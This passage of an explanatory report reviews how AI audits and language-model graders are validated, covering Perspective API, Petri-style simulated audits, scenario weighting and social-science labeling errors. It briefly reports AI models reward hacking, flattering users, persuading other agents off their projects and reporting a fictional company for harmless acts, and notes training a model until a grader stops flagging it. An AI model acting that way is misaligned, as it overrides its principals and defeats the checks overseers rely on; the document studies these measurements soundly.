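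Annotators confirmed only 43% of the flags for refusing and 38% of those for changing the proposal. Smith and colleagues therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds. The approval results are more reliable because they come from the reviewing agent's recorded decision, not from a grader. In the study's fifth setting, another model judged whether one research agent had drawn a second away from its original project. Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points, but none of the 300 transcripts came from that setting, so the annotators did not check the judgments behind that number.

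### Perspective API, a toxicity score that became a standard

Before language models could grade transcripts, researchers often measured harmful output with Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Well-known benchmarks adopted it, which encouraged other researchers to use it so that their results would be comparable. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

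Researchers had tested Perspective many times, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that the tests could not establish construct validity. The tests typically compared its scores with existing human labels. Some labels were for a different concept, such as hate speech. Others were for toxicity but usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. In that case, good agreement shows that the software learned the scheme, but doesn't show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

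Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the scheme let annotators apply the label when only one of these was true. An experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite also casts doubt on whether toxic comments drive people away, since people spent less time on social media when researchers hid toxic posts from them.

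Researchers also used the score for concepts it was not designed to measure. On tweets by members of Congress, no cutoff on the score gave an F1 above 0.33 against human coding of political incivility.

Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so scores from different years are not comparable. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed.

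Hartmann and colleagues' other main objection is that developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filters with such a tool removes harmless sentences about gay people, and a model trained on the remaining text will probably write fewer such sentences. The same tool then gives that model a better toxicity score, so the filter's mistake looks like an improvement.

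Graders such as Petri's avoid some of these problems. They read the whole conversation, while Perspective scored each text without context and used only its first 501 characters. But developers replace language models every few months, and a new grader may apply the same instructions differently. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that researchers can have a new grader score old Petri transcripts without rerunning the tests, which shows how much of a change in scores comes from the grader. If people had also labeled a fixed set of those transcripts, their labels would show whether the new grader is more accurate or just different. The problem of filtering and grading with one tool can also recur. A developer who trains a model until a particular grader stops flagging its behavior needs a different source of labels to show that the training worked.

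### What a rate from invented scenarios means

Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% for severe reality distortion is an estimate for one week of Claude conversations. If Bloom reports an elicitation rate of 30%, that is a share of scenarios that a model wrote in order to bring out the behavior. In either case, the overall rate is

rate = Σ wₛ × pₛ

where pₛ is how often the target misbehaves in situation s, and wₛ is that situation's share of the test. In a random sample of real conversations, the shares reflect how often each situation occurs. In a simulated test, whoever writes the seeds decides them. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds in Petri "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models. Meridian Labs gives similar advice.

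Comparisons can depend on the mix too, as this invented example shows.

| Rate of misbehavior | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with an employer | 40% | 10% |
| Requests for feedback on work | 2% | 20% |
| Average, half of each | 21% | 15% |
| Average, 10% conflicts and 90% feedback | 5.8% | 19% |

Model A looks worse in a test with equal numbers of each scenario, but it would do much better in an office where people mostly ask for feedback. Reporting results separately for each type of scenario avoids this problem.

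Scores also depend on how the auditor stages a scenario. Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's tests more realistic by having the auditor draft several versions of each message and letting a copy of the target choose the one that looked most like real use. Scores for concerning behavior rose for three targets and fell for a fourth, GPT-5.5. In another experiment, they gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, with rollbacks, and kept only the most concerning version of each conversation. Scores rose for all three targets tested. This is expected, because if a target misbehaves in 5% of attempts, an auditor with ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once.

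Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that giving Petri's auditor extra material before it tested coding agents could greatly change the scores for reward hacking, even though the targets stayed the same. When the auditor had records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 for one pairing of auditor and target. Most of the overall effect remained when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract. When it got an unrelated codebase for inspiration, the average for another pairing fell from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material consistently affected scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, so the problem may be worse for some behaviors than others.

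Slater and colleagues' three graders agreed moderately well with one another (alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behavior), but the study reports no human labels. One of its sycophancy tests shows why people should read transcripts with low scores. The auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so there was no conversation to grade. The test got the lowest possible score, which looks the same as good behavior in an average.

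Simulated tests are better suited to experiments than to estimating how common a behavior is. Anthropic used Petri to place models in fictional companies where they came across evidence of wrongdoing, and changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported the wrongdoing less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some tried to report the company even when it was only dumping clean water into the ocean. These comparisons help identify what influences the models, even though nobody knows how often such situations arise. A single transcript can also show that the target is capable of doing something dangerous in that setting, if people confirm that it did so.

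Simulated transcripts are also convenient for testing a grader. Smith and colleagues paid between £3 and £8 per rating, plus bonuses, so their 353 ratings cost less than £3,000 before bonuses. But a grader that is precise on simulated transcripts may not be precise on real traffic. Suppose a grader catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 97% of its flags will be correct in a simulated test where 30% of replies are sycophantic, but only about 8% will be correct in real traffic if 0.1% of replies are sycophantic.

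Researchers could make simulated rates more meaningful by starting from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had Petri's auditor recreate the rest. Even with the best single method for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the real session as more realistic over 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sessions also came from AI safety researchers, who are not typical users. A random sample of opening messages from consenting users would match the mix of requests in real use, but the auditor would still generate the rest of each conversation.

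## How social scientists validate their own use of language models

Social scientists now use language models as graders too. A political scientist who has a model label thousands of posts as hostile or friendly faces the same choices as someone auditing a chatbot. Desai and colleagues examined how well social scientists validate such labels and found that the checks were patchy, even in leading journals.

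### Fifty measurement tasks in leading journals

Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight journals covering political science, sociology, psychology and general behavioral science. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. Most tasks involved labeling texts or other data, and the results of 38 were central to the paper's claims.

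| Practice | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Named the concept in a word or short phrase, with no definition | 29 |
| Gave the model a detailed definition, with rules for what to include and exclude | 4 |
| Reported no validation | 8 |
| Reported the prompt | 45 |
| Reported how they turned the model's answer into a label or number | 6 |
| Reported how they handled refusals and other unusable answers | 21 |

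Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with existing labels.

One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without saying what "offensive" meant. Human coders can draw on shared training and discuss hard cases, but nobody can trace where a model's interpretation comes from. The main purpose of a definition is to give people something to check the labels against. Desai and colleagues don't insist that it go into the prompt, because other researchers have found that detailed definitions sometimes make models perform worse.

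In one case, researchers checked a model against human labels for 50 of 68,000 posts. Fifty is too few for any large collection. Even if the model matched the human labels on all 50, its true error rate could be nearly 6%, or about 4,000 mislabeled posts. The sample may also contain no examples of a rare category.

Unreported refusals can also bias a percentage. One team discarded posts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated its request until the model gave a number. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are offensive, and a model refuses to label 30% of these but only 1% of the others. If researchers drop the refusals, the measured share of offensive posts falls from 10% to 7.3%, even if every remaining label is correct. The risk is greater in audits of harmful behavior, because the grader may be most likely to refuse the conversations auditors are trying to count.

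Two people each coded about half of the papers in the survey, and one then reviewed the other's work, so there are no independent labels for calculating kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. That lack matters little for recording whether a paper printed its prompt, but more for deciding what kind of validity a check supports. Desai and colleagues note that different fields divide validity differently and that their scheme "is not meant to be prescriptive". The number of tasks with only one kind of evidence might change under another scheme.

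Desai and colleagues also describe the 27 papers as the first wave of a much larger body of research. The set includes every paper in these journals that met the criteria, but it isn't a sample of social science in general. They mostly excluded studies of models' own behavior, so their counts don't show how well AI audits are validated.

A more recent experiment supplemented a language model's scores with judgments from independent raters. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people practice comforting a chatbot that played someone in trouble. A language model scored their messages on behaviors such as validating emotions, and people who received feedback from an AI coach improved more. Because the coach and the scoring model both drew on principles of empathic communication, people might have just learned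 phrases that score well. The researchers therefore had independent raters choose the more empathic of two conversations, and report that the changes in behavior matched what the raters perceived as more empathic.

### How often the conclusions were wrong

A paper that skips validation may still reach the right conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They use "LLM hacking" for any false conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

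They took 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had human labels. Eighteen models labeled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task and producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran each test with the human labels, then repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

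The model's labels could suggest a difference that the human labels did not show, miss one that they did show, or reverse its direction. Baumann and colleagues combined the three error rates into one measure:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

They divide by two because the first rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two apply to hypotheses where the labels show one.

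| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False differences | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed differences | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed differences | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

Accurate labels did not always prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still carried a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. A few errors can create or hide a difference between groups if they fall mostly in one group.

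Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, this counts as a missed difference even though the two results are nearly identical. Baumann and colleagues found that the two estimates differed significantly in 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model. The rest may be mostly noise around the significance threshold.

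All 18 models are also out of date. The more capable ones did better, so current models would probably have a risk below 31% on the same tasks. But the gains were shrinking as models grew, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models only from 37% to 32%.

The researchers also asked how easily someone could produce a false result on purpose. By picking the right model and prompt, they could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reverse 68% of the real differences. The 94% is less surprising than it seems, because 18 models and five prompts give 90 chances, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference for 70% of the same hypotheses.

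### Two reasonable prompts, opposite findings

One of Baumann and colleagues' hypotheses was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. An invented example shows how a prompt's wording could reverse the result.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from each party. In the first prompt, the researcher asks whether a sentence supports free-market economic policy, and the model counts calls for tax cuts and deregulation. In the second, the researcher asks whether a sentence takes a right-wing position on the economy, and the model also counts promises to restrain public spending. Labour makes more of these promises, perhaps because it expects attacks on its economic record.

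| | Conservative | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about tax cuts or deregulation | 150 | 100 |
| Sentences about restraining spending | 60 | 160 |
| Right-wing share, first prompt | 15% | 10% |
| Right-wing share, second prompt | 21% | 26% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01), but they point in opposite directions. The prompts still produce the same label for 89% of the sentences (kappa = 0.63), so a researcher who looked only at agreement might conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

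The two prompts gave 220 sentences different labels because nobody had decided whether promising to restrain spending counts as right-wing. Neither prompt is carelessly written, and the model makes no obvious mistake with either, so a researcher who ran only one would probably never discover the problem. A researcher who ran both could read all 220 sentences in an hour or two, notice what they had in common, and add a rule to the codebook.

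Baumann and colleagues found that, for the same model and task, F1 scores differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst prompts. Whether a prompt was short or detailed, and whether it included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation that their statistical model could account for. But these general features are a poor guide to whether a particular wording will change a particular finding.

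### Which remedies helped

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Using 1,000 human labels and ignoring the model worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20%. With 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. That rate was 30% to 38% when researchers used human labels where they had them and the model's labels everywhere else, without any correction.

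The result for 100 labels needs some care because a small sample rarely shows any differences, true or false. Even random labels produced false differences at a rate of only 8%. The result for 1,000 labels is more convincing because it also counts missed differences. But no dataset in the study had more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of each. In an audit of a million conversations, 1,000 labels would miss many small differences that a full reading could detect.

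Statistical corrections such as design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed and reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. This is partly because corrected confidence intervals reflect uncertainty more accurately and are often too wide to rule out zero.

Other remedies helped less. Choosing the model that best matched the human labels lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Having people label the texts that were hardest for the model was little better than having them label texts chosen at random.

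Baumann and colleagues also found no relationship between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. This evidence is too weak to show that audits can ignore disagreement between annotators, because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and only five tasks had measured agreement below 100%.

To prevent both accidents and deliberate selection, they recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting the results from all of them. An auditor comparing two chatbots could choose three graders and four prompts in advance. If the newer chatbot looked more sycophantic in all 12 combinations, the wording of one prompt could not explain the result. If it looked more sycophantic in only seven, the auditor should not report a difference without more human coding.

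### Journal rules and reporting checklists

Journals have begun to require authors to disclose their use of AI. In April 2026, Reiter and Berinsky's *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* told authors submitting to the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) to report the exact version of each tool where possible, and warned that "ChatGPT" was not specific enough. The AJPS policy in force since August requires the version only "when available". Authors must still describe what they used AI for and how people oversaw it, and editors can reject a paper for failing to disclose this. The policy does not require a codebook, a human-labeled sample or a measure of agreement.

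*Political Analysis* (2025) has its own staff reproduce a paper's results before final acceptance. This catches missing data and faulty code, but rerunning an analysis on stored labels will produce the same numbers even if the labels are wrong.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for this kind of research. Sixty-eight experts rated 29 proposed items for the checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, and a panel of 80 then voted on a revised list. The final checklist contains the 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept it short because critics of such lists complain that authors tick boxes without thinking. For comparison, *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes a checklist for health care research with 19 main items and 50 sub-items.

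GUIDE-LLM also covers studies of language models themselves, so it would apply to many AI audits. One such study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), includes the checklist. The table applies the main items in the *GUIDE-LLM* template to an audit of chatbot conversations.

| Item | What the auditors would disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of each model that summarized, titled or graded conversations, and when they used it |
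| Prompts | The full wording, and whether they changed it after seeing results |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and number of runs |
| Personal data | Whether users consented to this analysis, and how the auditors protected their data |
| Human validation | Who checked the output, how independently they worked, how the auditors chose the cases, and how often the reviewers agreed |
| Post-processing | What they did with refusals, malformed answers and discarded data |
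| Code | Whether they shared the scripts that ran the models |
| Competing interests | Whether they work for, or receive funding from, a company with a stake in the result |

The human validation item is the most useful for readers of an audit, because its instructions distinguish between labeling independently and approving a model's output afterwards. Under this item, Anthropic's 2024 paper on Clio would have had to state how many people reviewed the summaries and how often they agreed.

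However, GUIDE-LLM requires disclosure but not validation, so authors can answer "No" to the question about human validation and still complete the form. None of the 14 items is specifically for a definition of the concept, which 29 of the 50 tasks in Desai and colleagues' survey lacked. Comparing results with those of other models is optional because that item did not get enough votes. The researcher with the manifestos could therefore fill in every required item after running one model with one prompt, and readers could not tell that another prompt reversed the finding.

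Other proposals address some of these gaps. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to identify which findings most need checking with other models or later versions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes that researchers declare whether their conclusions depend on a model's behavior generalizing beyond the study. The conclusion that a chatbot is sycophantic would depend on this, because it attributes a lasting trait to the chatbot, but a report that it flattered a user in one conversation would not.
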